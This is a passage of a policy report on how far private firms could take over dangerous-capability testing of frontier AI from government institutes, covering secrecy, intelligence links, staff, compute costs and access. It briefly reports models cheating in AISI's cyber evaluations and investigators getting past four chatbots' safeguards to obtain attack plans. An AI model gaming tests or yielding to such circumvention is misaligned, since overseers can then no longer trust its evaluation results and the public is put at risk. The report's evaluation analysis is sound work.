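That experience would be most useful for checking proxy tasks and grading answers. A university chemist could write a task about a harmless compound and explain why it is difficult, and a Dstl chemist could then say whether the controlled substance is difficult for the same reason. When grading, the Dstl chemist could recognise a method that looks right on paper but fails in the laboratory. A private assurer could not easily check this because it would need a licence to try the method.

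A short loan of government expertise could be enough. Suppose an assurer writes 50 tasks and ranks them by how closely they match the dangerous steps. A Dstl chemist might need a few days to strike out the poor ones, and could do so without giving reasons. The assurer would get a better test while learning very little secret information, but it and anyone reading its report would have to trust the chemist's judgement.

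AISI already has access to this kind of help. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists "defence science agencies" among the government experts who work closely with AISI, though it does not name Dstl or describe how AISI and the agencies divide the work. In the United States, Scale AI's chemistry test with CAISI shows that a private firm can help build a test in this field when a government is willing to work with it.

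AI developers are recruiting their own specialists. An Anthropic job advertisement asked for at least five years' experience in defence against chemical weapons or explosives (Mediafax, *Anthropic caută un expert în arme pentru a opri „utilizarea abuzivă catastrofală”*, a Romanian article based on BBC reporting). OpenAI was offering up to $455,000 for a researcher in biological and chemical risks. By July 2026 Anthropic was recruiting analysts for nuclear, chemical and biological harm (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm*). An assurer could recruit from the same pool if it could afford the salaries.

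### How much of the knowledge is secret

Sceptics of the government's 2023 claim can argue that most of the relevant knowledge is already public or known to private scientists. A would-be attacker has no access to secret files either, so a private tester with a good library and a few experienced specialists may know enough to judge whether a model could help such a person.

A recent American test supports this argument, at least for conventional attacks. In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They got round all four chatbots' safeguards and obtained attack plans in under 12 hours each, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November. Two chatbots produced plans involving an explosive device, and the other two produced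 plans to attack the electricity grid. GAO did not test for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

The investigators checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. A bomb squad commander reviewed the explosives plans and confirmed that the devices would work, according to Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*. Visits to the proposed sites revealed mistakes, including misplaced roads and high walls that would have blocked the view, according to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack*. GAO said that the details "were not novel" and that many were on the internet.

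None of these checks seems to have required classified knowledge. Police forces, armies and demolition companies employ people who understand explosives, and a private assurer could hire a retired one. GAO's official status may still have helped, since a serving commander would probably be more reluctant to discuss a bomb plan with an unknown company.

The test's main weakness, which also had nothing to do with secrecy, was that it did not compare the chatbots with an ordinary internet search. Anthropic asked whether the chatbots had given the investigators any advantage over such a search, as IBTimes UK reported in *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks*. GAO accepted that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside its remit. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that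 the investigators also added outside sources and their own experience to the chatbots' answers, which makes the chatbots' contribution harder to isolate. Hong and colleagues avoided both problems by giving a second group only the internet, a design that a private assurer could copy.

Defenders of the government's claim can reasonably reply that public information mixes true and false statements, and that an attacker's main difficulty may be telling them apart. A model that can do this is more dangerous than one that just repeats the literature, but a tester who can't tell them apart either won't notice the difference. Many private specialists with direct experience of weapons gained it in government and remain bound by secrecy, so they can bring their judgement to a new employer but may be unable to explain it to colleagues. Expertise is also unevenly spread. A US Department of Homeland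 Security report cited "inconsistent access" to specialists in these weapons when it called for industry, government and academia to keep working together, as Axios reported in *DHS* (2024).

This reply is strongest for nuclear weapons, where the law keeps the information needed to check a model's answers under government control. It is weaker for chemistry, where a few days of an official's time might be enough, and weakest for biology, where private researchers have run the most informative public experiment so far. Government specialists can also misjudge what beginners can do, because their knowledge comes largely from state programmes with trained staff and proper laboratories. A step that was easy for those teams may be too hard for an amateur.

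Governments could measure how much classified knowledge adds to their testing. They could give the same model to two equally skilled teams, one with access to classified files and one without, and ask each to pick the hardest step, design proxies for it and grade the same set of answers. If the teams agreed on 95 answers out of 100, there would be little reason to keep private assurers out of that field. If they agreed on only 60, officials would have good evidence for the 2023 claim, and they could publish the agreement rate without revealing any of the answers.

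## Links to intelligence agencies and the testing of cyber capabilities

Cyber-attack methods change much faster than chemical or nuclear weapons, so the secrets that could most improve a cyber test are often about what attackers are doing now. Intelligence agencies collect such secrets. Britain's GCHQ and America's National Security Agency (NSA) intercept foreign communications, break into foreign computer systems and help defend networks at home. They can tell testers about real attackers, undisclosed weaknesses and real defences, and explain what a result means for national security.

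### What an agency can tell a tester

Knowledge of real attackers improves the threat model. Suppose a criminal gang is good at getting into company networks but usually gets lost once inside. An AI model that helped it find its way around would make it much more dangerous, while one that wrote better fraudulent emails would hardly matter. An agency that reads the gang's messages may know where it gets stuck. Outsiders mostly see attacks that got far enough for someone to notice, so they know less about the ones that failed early.

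Intelligence agencies' knowledge of software flaws and network defences helps testers design tasks. GCHQ and the NSA both find software flaws and keep some of them secret, even from the software's makers. A tester could put one of these flaws into a simulated network to see whether the model discovers it, knowing that the answer was not in the training data. This would be risky if the model ran on the developer's servers, because the developer would then have a record of the flaw. An agency that protects government networks also knows how defenders arrange and monitor them, which could make a simulation more realistic.

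An intelligence agency's judgement of national security helps testers interpret a result and ministers act on it. Suppose a test shows that a model can take over a weakly defended network. With the same test score, the model would threaten 100 of the country's 2,000 most important organisations if 5% of them have networks that weak, but 800 if 40% do. Officials may also know that a hostile state already has equally good tools, in which case releasing the model would add little to what that state can do.

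### The British links

AISI employs people who know the intelligence agencies well, though it is not an intelligence agency itself. Its interim director came from GCHQ, it has policy, operations and strategy staff from the national security community, and its advisory board includes national security leaders.

AISI's closest published work is with the NCSC, the cyber-defence arm of GCHQ. In September 2025 they examined whether the system for reporting software flaws could also work for weaknesses in AI safeguards, according to AISI's list of publications. In 2026 they published joint advice on how defenders can use advanced AI and prepare for attackers who use it. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) describes the usual division of work, in which AISI tracks what models can do and bodies such as the NCSC advise businesses.

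Most of this cooperation comes after a test, when officials decide what to tell the public, but the NCSC's review of the Zero Energy design could have changed the test itself. Neither body has disclosed how much secret material reaches AISI's testers. A director from GCHQ knows whom to ask for it, but the need-to-know principle still applies.

### The TRAINS Taskforce

CAISI is part of a civilian standards agency, so it has to get its intelligence from elsewhere in the American government. It chairs the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which NIST announced on 20 November 2024. The Department of Defense joined through the NSA and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. The Department of Homeland Security joined through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. The other founding members were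 the Department of Energy, with its laboratories, and the National Institutes of Health.

By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies. It covers critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities as well as cyber, nuclear, chemical and biological risks. Members lend specialists, equipment and other resources, and together they develop new tests, assess risks and carry out red-teaming.

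A private assurer could hire a former NSA analyst or pay a laboratory for advice, but it could not assemble this group without the government's help. However, the membership list is only weak evidence that the group improves tests. NIST's announcement describes what members would contribute but gives no example of a test that came out differently because the NSA took part.

### The classified benchmark

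President Trump gave the NSA a larger role on 2 June 2026, when he signed Executive Order 14409. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), requires the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. They must consult the White House and NIST, among others.

The same officials must choose a threshold on this benchmark. The NSA's director decides whether a model that reaches it is a "covered frontier model", after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the head of CISA. The order does not define the term further. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), put the deadline for the benchmark at 1 August 2026. It also told Congress that the order left unclear which organisations should do technical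 work such as building the benchmark, and with what resources.

The director can label a model as dangerous but cannot use the order to keep it off the market, because the order expressly does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval for releasing a model. The developer of a covered model can choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model, and can help officials select those partners.

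Lawyers who advise AI companies have been uneasy about the arrangement. Ropes & Gray, an American law firm, pointed out that developers may not know in advance whether their models meet the secret criteria, and that the public will have no chance to comment on them. WSGR Data Advisor, a publication of the law firm Wilson Sonsini, added that a developer would have little means to challenge a designation. Officials have to share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

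Secrecy keeps a benchmark's tasks out of training data and lets the NSA use real flaws without revealing them to adversaries. A private company can also keep its questions secret, as Scale AI did with its chemistry test, but it has no government secrets to put in them.

The disadvantage of classified testing is that fewer people can spot mistakes. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Because AISI published that finding, other testers could look for the same problem in their own work. If models cheated on the classified benchmark, uncleared researchers could not detect it, and NSA testers who did might be unable to warn outsiders.

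### What officials have said since

Speaking about the programme on 27 August 2026, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said that the agency was in talks with leading developers and wanted "access to all the models", according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba*. He did not name the companies, confirm that any had supplied an unreleased model, or say whether the voluntary programme was fully running. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) nevertheless describes the agency as taking a key role in the programme.

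In August the White House told developers that the programme would exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download, alter and run on their own computers. This is a large gap, because nobody can recall an open-weight model after release, so its developer has even more reason to find out beforehand what it can do. Officials may have thought early access pointless for a model that everyone will soon have.

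The NSA also wants these models for its own work. In June, DiMolfetta reported that some of the agency's staff could no longer use one of Anthropic's most capable models (*Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, 2026). In September, the NSA's cybersecurity chief said that AI would help analysts work "much faster" on tasks that now take days or weeks (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*, 2026).

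### "The Last Ones"

AISI's published cyber tests partly show how much a tester needs an intelligence agency. The best known is "The Last Ones", a cyber range (a simulated network that people or AI models can attack without harming anyone). It imitates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026).

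The model starts with a foothold inside a network, moves through it and tries to copy data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the 32 steps of this attack, which testers group into nine milestones to score partial progress. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes.

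AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete success in April 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and for a version of Mythos Preview from later in its training. In July, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

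| Model | Published in 2026 | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | July | 1 of 10 |

Small differences in this table mean little. Even if the two checkpoints of Mythos Preview were equally good, chance would split their nine completions in 20 attempts at least as unevenly as six to three more than a third of the time. Better evidence of progress comes from AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", which the newer checkpoint completed in three of ten attempts and the earlier one failed to complete.

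Because the attack is long, a small improvement in the success rate per step can also make a large difference to how often a model finishes. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need a success rate of about 96% per step to finish three times in ten, and about 98% to finish six times in ten. In practice, some steps are much harder than others, and models tend to get stuck on those.

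TechInformed noted in *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* that Kimi K3's single success came on a deliberately vulnerable network. The model reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the two institutes judged it significantly weaker than those models. Two other open-weight models also trailed the leaders. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, and DeepSeek V4-Pro fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

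The range has no active defenders, and models are not penalised for setting off security alerts. AISI therefore concluded in April only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had gained access. AISI could not say for sure whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

### Who built the range

AISI says it built the cyber range "The Last Ones". But in a statement on SpecterOps' page *Cyber Ranges for AI*, AISI thanks the company, which later helped with Zero Energy, for "designing and building" its ranges. Most likely, AISI commissioned the range and set its requirements, and SpecterOps did much of the design and construction.

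Clients pay SpecterOps to attack their networks and show them how it got in. SpecterOps says its AI test scenarios come from methods that worked in those engagements. Neither AISI nor SpecterOps mentions any secret information. AISI has published a paper describing the range, and in the original tests the model used hacking tools that anyone can download.

Classified information may still have played a part, since AISI would be unlikely to announce it. But a company with this experience could design 32 realistic steps without it. SpecterOps offers dozens of ready-made scenarios and sells to AI developers as well as governments, so a private assurer could buy something similar. Running the test is also cheap. AISI estimated that one full attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 costs about $85 at advertised prices.

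AISI has trouble finding good cyber ranges, though this has little to do with secrecy. Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that most existing ranges were built to train people or to test older kinds of AI. Training exercises tend to teach one weakness at a time, without the false leads and tedious exploration of a real attack. The people who could build better ranges are usually busy defending real networks.

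Ghanem, who worked on these ranges at AISI, also said that the institute had commissioned its own hacking challenges because it understood the risks it wanted to model better than the organisers of public competitions did. This might reflect its links with intelligence agencies, but it might equally reflect those organisers' aim of entertaining skilled players.

At the end of the talk, he said that if there were a cheap way to learn where real attackers get stuck, AISI should use that too, and that without one, realistic ranges were probably the best approach. An intelligence agency might know where attackers get stuck. His comment suggests that in early 2025 AISI's range designers could not easily get that information, even though the institute is part of government.

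### What private firms already know

Companies that sell threat intelligence also study real attackers. They investigate break-ins, collect malicious software from customers' computers and track particular groups for years. In 2013 the American company Mandiant published a report that traced thefts from 141 organisations to a unit of the Chinese military. In December 2020 another security company, FireEye, discovered a hacking campaign that the American government had not noticed. The hackers had tampered with software from SolarWinds to get into thousands of organisations, including American government departments.

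British regulators already trust private firms to turn this knowledge into tests. Under the Bank of England's CBEST scheme, accredited companies work out who might attack a particular bank and how, then use those methods against the bank's live systems and the staff who defend them. This is close to building a threat model and designing a task.

Some firms apply the same skills to AI. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* tests models on multi-stage attacks, using diagrams that record what an attacker must achieve before each move. The company developed it because a model may handle separate tasks well but fail to put them in order or recover from its own mistakes. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* sets out a way to score the difficulty of a whole operation. AISI worked with Irregular on a study of how much compute a model needs to show its full cyber ability.

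Private results have also broadly agreed with the government's. CyberScoop reported that Palo Alto Networks, a large security company, ran its own tests of Claude Mythos and reached conclusions similar to AISI's. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete reliably had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. It calculated a similar doubling time, 4.2 months, from data on software tasks from METR, a non-profit without a spy agency behind it. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, because software work is broader than hacking, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later did better than AISI's trend had predicted.

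The next improvement that testers want is a network with active defenders. RAND, a non-profit research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, called for such tests in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, after running its own experiments with AI agents. SimSpace, which sells ranges where defenders can practise against simulated attacks, says that US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, already uses its product. If the vendor's claim is right, the American military buys from private industry the kind of environment that a testing firm would need.

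Private firms know much less than intelligence agencies about what attackers intend to do next. Firms see what hackers leave behind on customers' computers, whereas an agency may overhear the planning or learn which hostile government ordered the attack. A company also sees only its own customers, so it cannot easily judge how many of the country's power stations or hospitals are as weak as a simulated network. An assurer could run "The Last Ones" and report the score accurately, then leave the NCSC to work out what the score means for Britain.

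The government's stock of undisclosed software flaws is probably less important for testing than it seems. Private researchers regularly find new flaws, and a tester can use one that became public after the model's training ended. A tester can also ask the model to search for unknown flaws in current software. If the model finds one, experts can confirm it without a secret list of flaws by reproducing the attack on a separate copy of the software.

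### When the agency also carries out attacks

An agency that breaks into foreign networks may want to use the model it is helping to test. GCHQ and the Ministry of Defence run the National Cyber Force, which attacks adversaries' computer systems. The NSA's director has traditionally also commanded US Cyber Command. On 5 June 2026, three days after his order on testing, Trump told the national security agencies to work with industry to give their staff wide access to the most advanced models, according to the Congressional Research Service.

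These two interests can conflict in an ordinary test. Suppose a model finds an unknown flaw in widely used software. A private assurer would normally tell the software's maker, who could fix it for everyone. An intelligence agency might prefer to keep the flaw to use in its own operations, even though another user could later find it with the same model. An agency might also be slow to recommend safeguards that would make the model less useful to its own staff.

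The agencies have policies that partly address the concern about undisclosed flaws. GCHQ has said since 2018 that its default is to report a flaw to the maker, and that it keeps one secret only after officials have weighed the national interest. The American government has a similar process. Trump's order also set up a clearing house, led by the Treasury with advice from the NSA and CISA, to find software flaws and coordinate repairs. Outsiders cannot check how often an agency withholds a flaw, because those decisions are secret.

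In August, Kosiba promised that people would "double-, triple-check" what the models produce to make sure that the NSA obeys the law. That addresses a different concern, because an agency can obey the law and still prefer a more capable model. The order does require confidentiality rules and limits on use when developers give the government early access. A developer could try to negotiate a ban on using its unreleased model in operations, but would have to trust the NSA to honor it.

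Some developers may refuse to cooperate. Ropes & Gray warned that a developer outside the United States could face objections from its own government if it handed a model to an American spy agency. A developer might accept a private assurer more readily if the assurer did not pass everything it learned to the agency. That condition would be hard to meet if the assurer depended on the agency for its threat model.

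## Skilled staff, computing power and money

A government can withhold its secrets from testing firms, but it doesn't have the same control over skilled people or computers. It hires engineers in the same market as everyone else, where some of the best-paid jobs are at the companies whose models it tests.

### The skills a test needs

A full programme of dangerous-capability tests needs at least five kinds of specialist:

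- Machine-learning engineers connect the model to its tools and keep thousands of automated runs going.
- Elicitation specialists work out why a model failed and whether a better prompt, tool or method would have let it succeed.
- Cyber specialists build the simulated networks and check whether a model really broke in or exploited a mistake in the test.
- Biologists and chemists write the tasks and mark the answers.
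- Statisticians decide how many attempts or volunteers a test needs, and whether a difference could be chance.

Statisticians are probably the easiest to find, because drug companies and universities train many of them. Biologists are also fairly plentiful, though few have worked on weapons. Elicitation is probably the scarcest skill. It has no established degree or career path, and people learn it by working with the newest models, which AI companies' staff use first. People who are good at elicitation and also understand cyber-attacks or virology are rarer still.

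### What AISI pays

Two AISI job adverts, *Software Engineer* and *Research Engineer*, give the institute's pay scale for technical staff:

| Level | Total pay | Base salary | Technical allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £35,720 | £29,280–£39,280 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £42,495 | £42,505–£52,505 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £55,805 | £49,195–£59,195 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £68,770 | £56,230–£66,230 |
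| 7 | £145,000 | £68,770 | £76,230 |

The allowance is ordinary salary, despite its civil service name, and makes up about half of most people's pay. The research post is also outside the government's usual pay framework for digital staff. AISI could not have offered these salaries on normal civil service terms, so the government had to make an exception to compete for staff. Pay elsewhere in the public sector can be much lower. In June 2026, the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, advertised a job in its offensive security unit at £45,505 to £51,465, although the unit is part of a government programme on AI security.

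AI companies can still easily outbid AISI for staff. OpenAI offered $455,000 for a researcher in biological and chemical risks, more than twice AISI's top salary.

AISI has nevertheless recruited well, with more than 100 technical staff. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. People who take a pay cut to join presumably want something else, such as early access to new models or the chance to advise ministers. A private assurer that could offer neither might have to pay more than AISI to hire the same person.

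Security rules exclude fewer potential staff than they might. AISI tells applicants that not every role needs vetting, and that Security Check clearance usually requires at least two years' recent residence in the UK, rather than the five the Home Office gives as normal. A private firm working for AISI could choose from more candidates if officials applied the same residence rule to it.

### A smaller and less stable American team

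CAISI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). AISI puts its own funding at £66 million a year. If each CAISI employee cost $250,000 in pay and overheads, $10 million would cover 40 people and leave nothing for computing. CAISI must therefore rely on specialists lent by other agencies through the TRAINS Taskforce for much of the work that AISI can do in-house.

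CAISI has also struggled to keep its leaders. Collin Burns became director in April 2026 and lost the job within days. The White House removed him after realising that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. In November CAISI still had no permanent director, and the head of its parent body, NIST, was filling in.

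In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. A team this small would miss three experienced people, even if they kept working on testing from there.

Britain hired AISI's leaders partly for their experience at AI companies, but similar experience seems to be why Burns lost his job. Governments can lose staff for political reasons that would matter much less to a private employer, so public money does not guarantee a stable team.

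### Private testers and the skills shortage

Some private testers can pay well for specialists. Irregular announced in September 2025 that it had raised $80 million in venture capital, more than CAISI would receive in seven years at its current budget. That money has to last until the company makes a profit, and it also pays for work other than testing. METR relies mainly on donations, so it can do research that no customer would buy, but it must keep persuading donors to support it.

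Ordinary assurance firms are in a weaker position. The UK government's 2025 roadmap says that assurers, particularly small ones, struggle to hire and keep people with the right mix of skills. That mix can include machine learning, law, governance and technical standards, and no recognised qualification covers it. Firms train auditors themselves because outside courses are expensive and often have little practical use.

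The government's answer is to bring professional bodies together to write a skills framework, which could later lead to a certificate for AI assurers. This would help a bank choose someone to check its lending software. It would do less for dangerous-capability testing, because the framework covers assurance in general and the hard part of these tests requires specialised skills. A good auditor of company procedures may not know how to get the best cyber performance out of a new model.

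The roadmap also estimates that the sector employs about 12,500 people across 524 firms, an average of 24 each. AISI has more than four times as many technical staff as the average firm has employees. The sector's gross value added of £1.01 billion comes to about £81,000 per employee, which has to cover both wages and profit. AISI pays at least £85,000 at its second-lowest grade. An assurer could match that only by charging much more than the sector does now.

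### Three tiers of testing

A tester needs enough people to react when a new model produces a surprise. In October 2024 AISI described a pilot system with three tiers:

- Tier 1 is automated. The tests cover many subjects and finish within a few days, though quality checks and reporting bring the total to one or two weeks. Confidence in the results is low, because nobody has had time to find out what the model can do at its best.
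- Tier 2 takes another one to two weeks. It follows when Tier 1 suggests that a model has a worrying ability that earlier ones lacked. Staff tailor their elicitation to the model, devise new ways round its safeguards, read through individual successes and failures, and bring in some expert red teaming.
- Tier 3 can take several weeks. AISI reserves it for large jumps in ability or worrying results in Tier 2. It includes full expert red teaming and sometimes an uplift study with human volunteers.

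AISI called the tiers a work in progress and did not know how reliably a cheap test predicts the result of an expensive one. If Tier 1 misses a dangerous ability, AISI may never run the slower tests that would have found it.

Testing a model in all three tiers, one after another, could easily take more than the 30 days of early access in Trump's June order. Testers limited to that window would have to run the tiers at the same time or leave something out. Running them together takes more people at once, and they need to be free when the model arrives. AISI has long-term funding and can keep specialists on the payroll between launches. A firm paid per test would have to find them other work or hope they were available when a developer called.

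### Why the computing budget changes the result

Staff can set up a test correctly and still get the wrong answer if they stop the model too soon. An AI agent working on a long task makes a plan, tries something, reads the result and tries again, using tokens at every step. Testers cap the number of tokens to control costs. The cap used to matter little because older models soon got stuck, and more tokens didn't help.

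That changed with the models of late 2025, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with Irregular. Each organisation tested models released before and during November 2025 on some of its own private cyber tasks. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, where in each turn the model takes an action and receives the result. Both shortened the record of earlier work as it grew, so that the model could keep going without running out of memory.

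The newer models made good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers normally allowed. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. AISI cautioned that it had run too few attempts to measure the success rates precisely, and that it could not fully separate the model's ability from the effect of the software around it.

Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points, so improvements become expensive. In AISI's example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. On that trend, each doubling adds about 5.4 points, and reaching 40% would take about 180 million tokens.

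A larger AISI study in 2026 covered 12 models and seven sets of tasks in cyber-attack, software, mathematics, medicine and academic knowledge. On the cyber tasks, AISI estimated each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the model completes 80% of the time. Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the best models' horizon from about two hours to 14, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. A tester who used the lower limit would therefore have substantially underestimated what the same models could do.

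Even 14 hours may be too low. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* shows that all ten models that attempted the cyber tasks were still improving as they approached the 50-million-token limit. Low token limits also make progress look slower. For models released over the previous year, the cyber trend was about 60% steeper at the higher limit, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens.

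How much extra computing helps depends on the subject. Going beyond the usual budget added about 12 percentage points on a set of very hard mathematics problems, but only 0.3 on one set of software tasks whose usual budget was already large. On medical questions, a budget more than 600 times the usual one made almost no difference. AISI thinks that extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work. A model writing a hacking tool can see at once whether it works and try again, but a model answering a written question about laboratory work usually gets no such feedback. Computing power is therefore likely to matter more for cyber tests than for question-and-answer tests in biology and chemistry, where a tester might do better to spend the money on another virologist.

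### What a set of tests costs

AISI's standard cyber set in the larger study has 71 tasks, and each model gets five attempts at each, which makes 355 attempts. In the joint study, an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, since many attempts end early. The long attack on "The Last Ones" costs about $85 for a full attempt of 100 million tokens by Claude Opus 4.6, or $0.85 per million. These figures give rough prices for testing one model:

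| Test | Attempts | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| 71 cyber tasks at the average price | 355 | $3,550 |
| The same tasks if every attempt cost $60 | 355 | $21,300 |
| "The Last Ones" | 10 | $850 |
| 71 much longer tasks, each using a billion tokens | 355 | about $300,000 |

At average prices, running the cyber set and "The Last Ones" costs $4,400 in total, less than a Level 5 engineer at AISI earns in two weeks. Testers usually run a set more than once. Trying five elicitation methods on both the public model and a reduced-safeguard version would cost $44,000, which any small firm with a serious customer could afford.

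Other evaluators spend roughly similar amounts. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that compares AI agents, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts across nine models, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). That is under $2 an attempt, but most of the tasks were much shorter than AISI's.

Computing may soon rival staff as an expense, as the last row of the table suggests. AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs for a task rises roughly in step with the time a person would take, from millions for an hour's work to billions for a week's. As models take on longer tasks, testers have to pay for longer attempts or stop measuring what the models can do. Ten sets of billion-token tasks a year would cost about $3 million, or 30% of CAISI's budget. At five times the price per token, they would cost one and a half times the whole budget.

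Testers can save some of this money by stopping early. AISI has released a free program that ends a series of attempts once more of them would barely change the estimate. *Optimal stopping* reports that the program cut 57% to 97% of planned runs without affecting the scores. However, AISI tried it on public question sets, where each run is short and testers can plan many repeats. With only five attempts per task, the program can cut less. It also requires extra data when a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, because a single success may be what the tester is looking for.

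Human studies can cost more than any of the tests in the table. If 150 volunteers work 20 hours a week for eight weeks at £15 an hour, their wages come to £360,000, excluding laboratory rent and supervision.

### Computing that money cannot buy quickly

AISI has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing through the national AI Research Resource and the exascale supercomputing programme, but this helps with only part of the work. The most capable closed models normally run on their developers' servers, so even a tester with its own computers needs the developer's permission and enough capacity on those servers. The public machines are useful for open-weight models, further training and research on safeguards. A private firm could rent computers from a cloud company for the same purposes, though at a higher price and perhaps after a wait.

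Classified computing is harder to buy. In May 2026, a shortage of advanced chips on classified networks was hampering efforts by the CIA, the NSA and other agencies to test or use the newest models, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The agencies depended mainly on Amazon's secure cloud, which Amazon had promised to expand as part of a $50 billion programme. At the time, a private tester without security clearance could probably buy commercial access to a newly released model and run it at full length more easily than the NSA could on its classified systems.

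A September 2026 press report, citing unnamed sources, put the NSA's spending on model testing in the billions of dollars. The agency has published no budget that would confirm this. If the figure is right, the NSA spends at least 100 times as much as CAISI and can draw on sums that neither CAISI nor a start-up could find. Some of that money might pay for chips and models that analysts also use for intelligence work, so the total would not show how much testing the agency does.

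### Who would pay a private assurer

If the 30-person London firm matched AISI by paying an average of £110,000, its salaries would come to £3.3 million a year. Taxes, pensions and offices might add half as much again, making £4.95 million, and £550,000 for computing would bring the total to £5.5 million, one-twelfth of AISI's annual budget. If the firm completed ten thorough tests a year, it would need to charge £550,000 for each to break even.

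With that money the firm could hire most of the specialists it needs, rent ordinary computers and commission a simulated network. It could not buy chips on a classified network without government approval, or hire experienced elicitation specialists faster than the field produces them. Training its own would take time and regular practice on new models. Of the resources the firm needs, only the classified systems are inherently governmental. AISI has an advantage in staff and computing because it already has a budget for them.

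AI developers are the obvious customers, since they already pay Irregular and half a million pounds is a small sum to a company that spends billions on computers. But only a handful of companies build frontier models, so an assurer that lost one customer could lose a fifth of its income. Associated Press notes that developers can also restrict what outside evaluators see or stop using them. These risks would make an assurer hesitate to hire ten virologists on permanent contracts.

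Businesses that use AI are a less likely source of money. A bank will pay to learn whether a model treats its borrowers fairly, because the bank would face the complaints. It gains little by paying to learn whether the model could help someone make a weapon, since it would bear the full cost of knowledge that benefits everyone. This may be one reason the roadmap says market incentives to invest in new assurance methods are weak.

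That leaves donors and governments. Donors already support METR, but their priorities can change. A government could pay for tests, as it does for other public safety work, without employing the testers itself. The £11 million fund that the roadmap announced for new assurance methods would cover this one firm for two years if the firm received all of it. A standing contract with AISI for ten tests a year would be more useful to the firm, because it could then keep its specialists between launches. The contract would cost about 8% of AISI's current budget.

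## Getting access to a model before release

Even a firm with skilled staff and plenty of computing power cannot test an unreleased model unless the developer agrees. Once the model is public, the firm can buy access like any other customer, but by then millions of people may be able to use any dangerous ability the model has.

### What a tester can ask for

A developer can grant or refuse each part of access separately:

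- It can supply the model during training, a few weeks before release, or only on launch day.
- It can leave the model available to testers for days or for months.
- It can supply the public version, a reduced-safeguard version, or several checkpoints, which are copies saved at different stages of training.
- It can show testers the model's internal workings, details of its training data and the results of the company's own tests, or keep all of these back.
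- It can let testers publish whatever they find, or insist on approving the report first.

Developers mostly settle the terms of access case by case. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the standards as fragmented and set ad hoc by AI companies.

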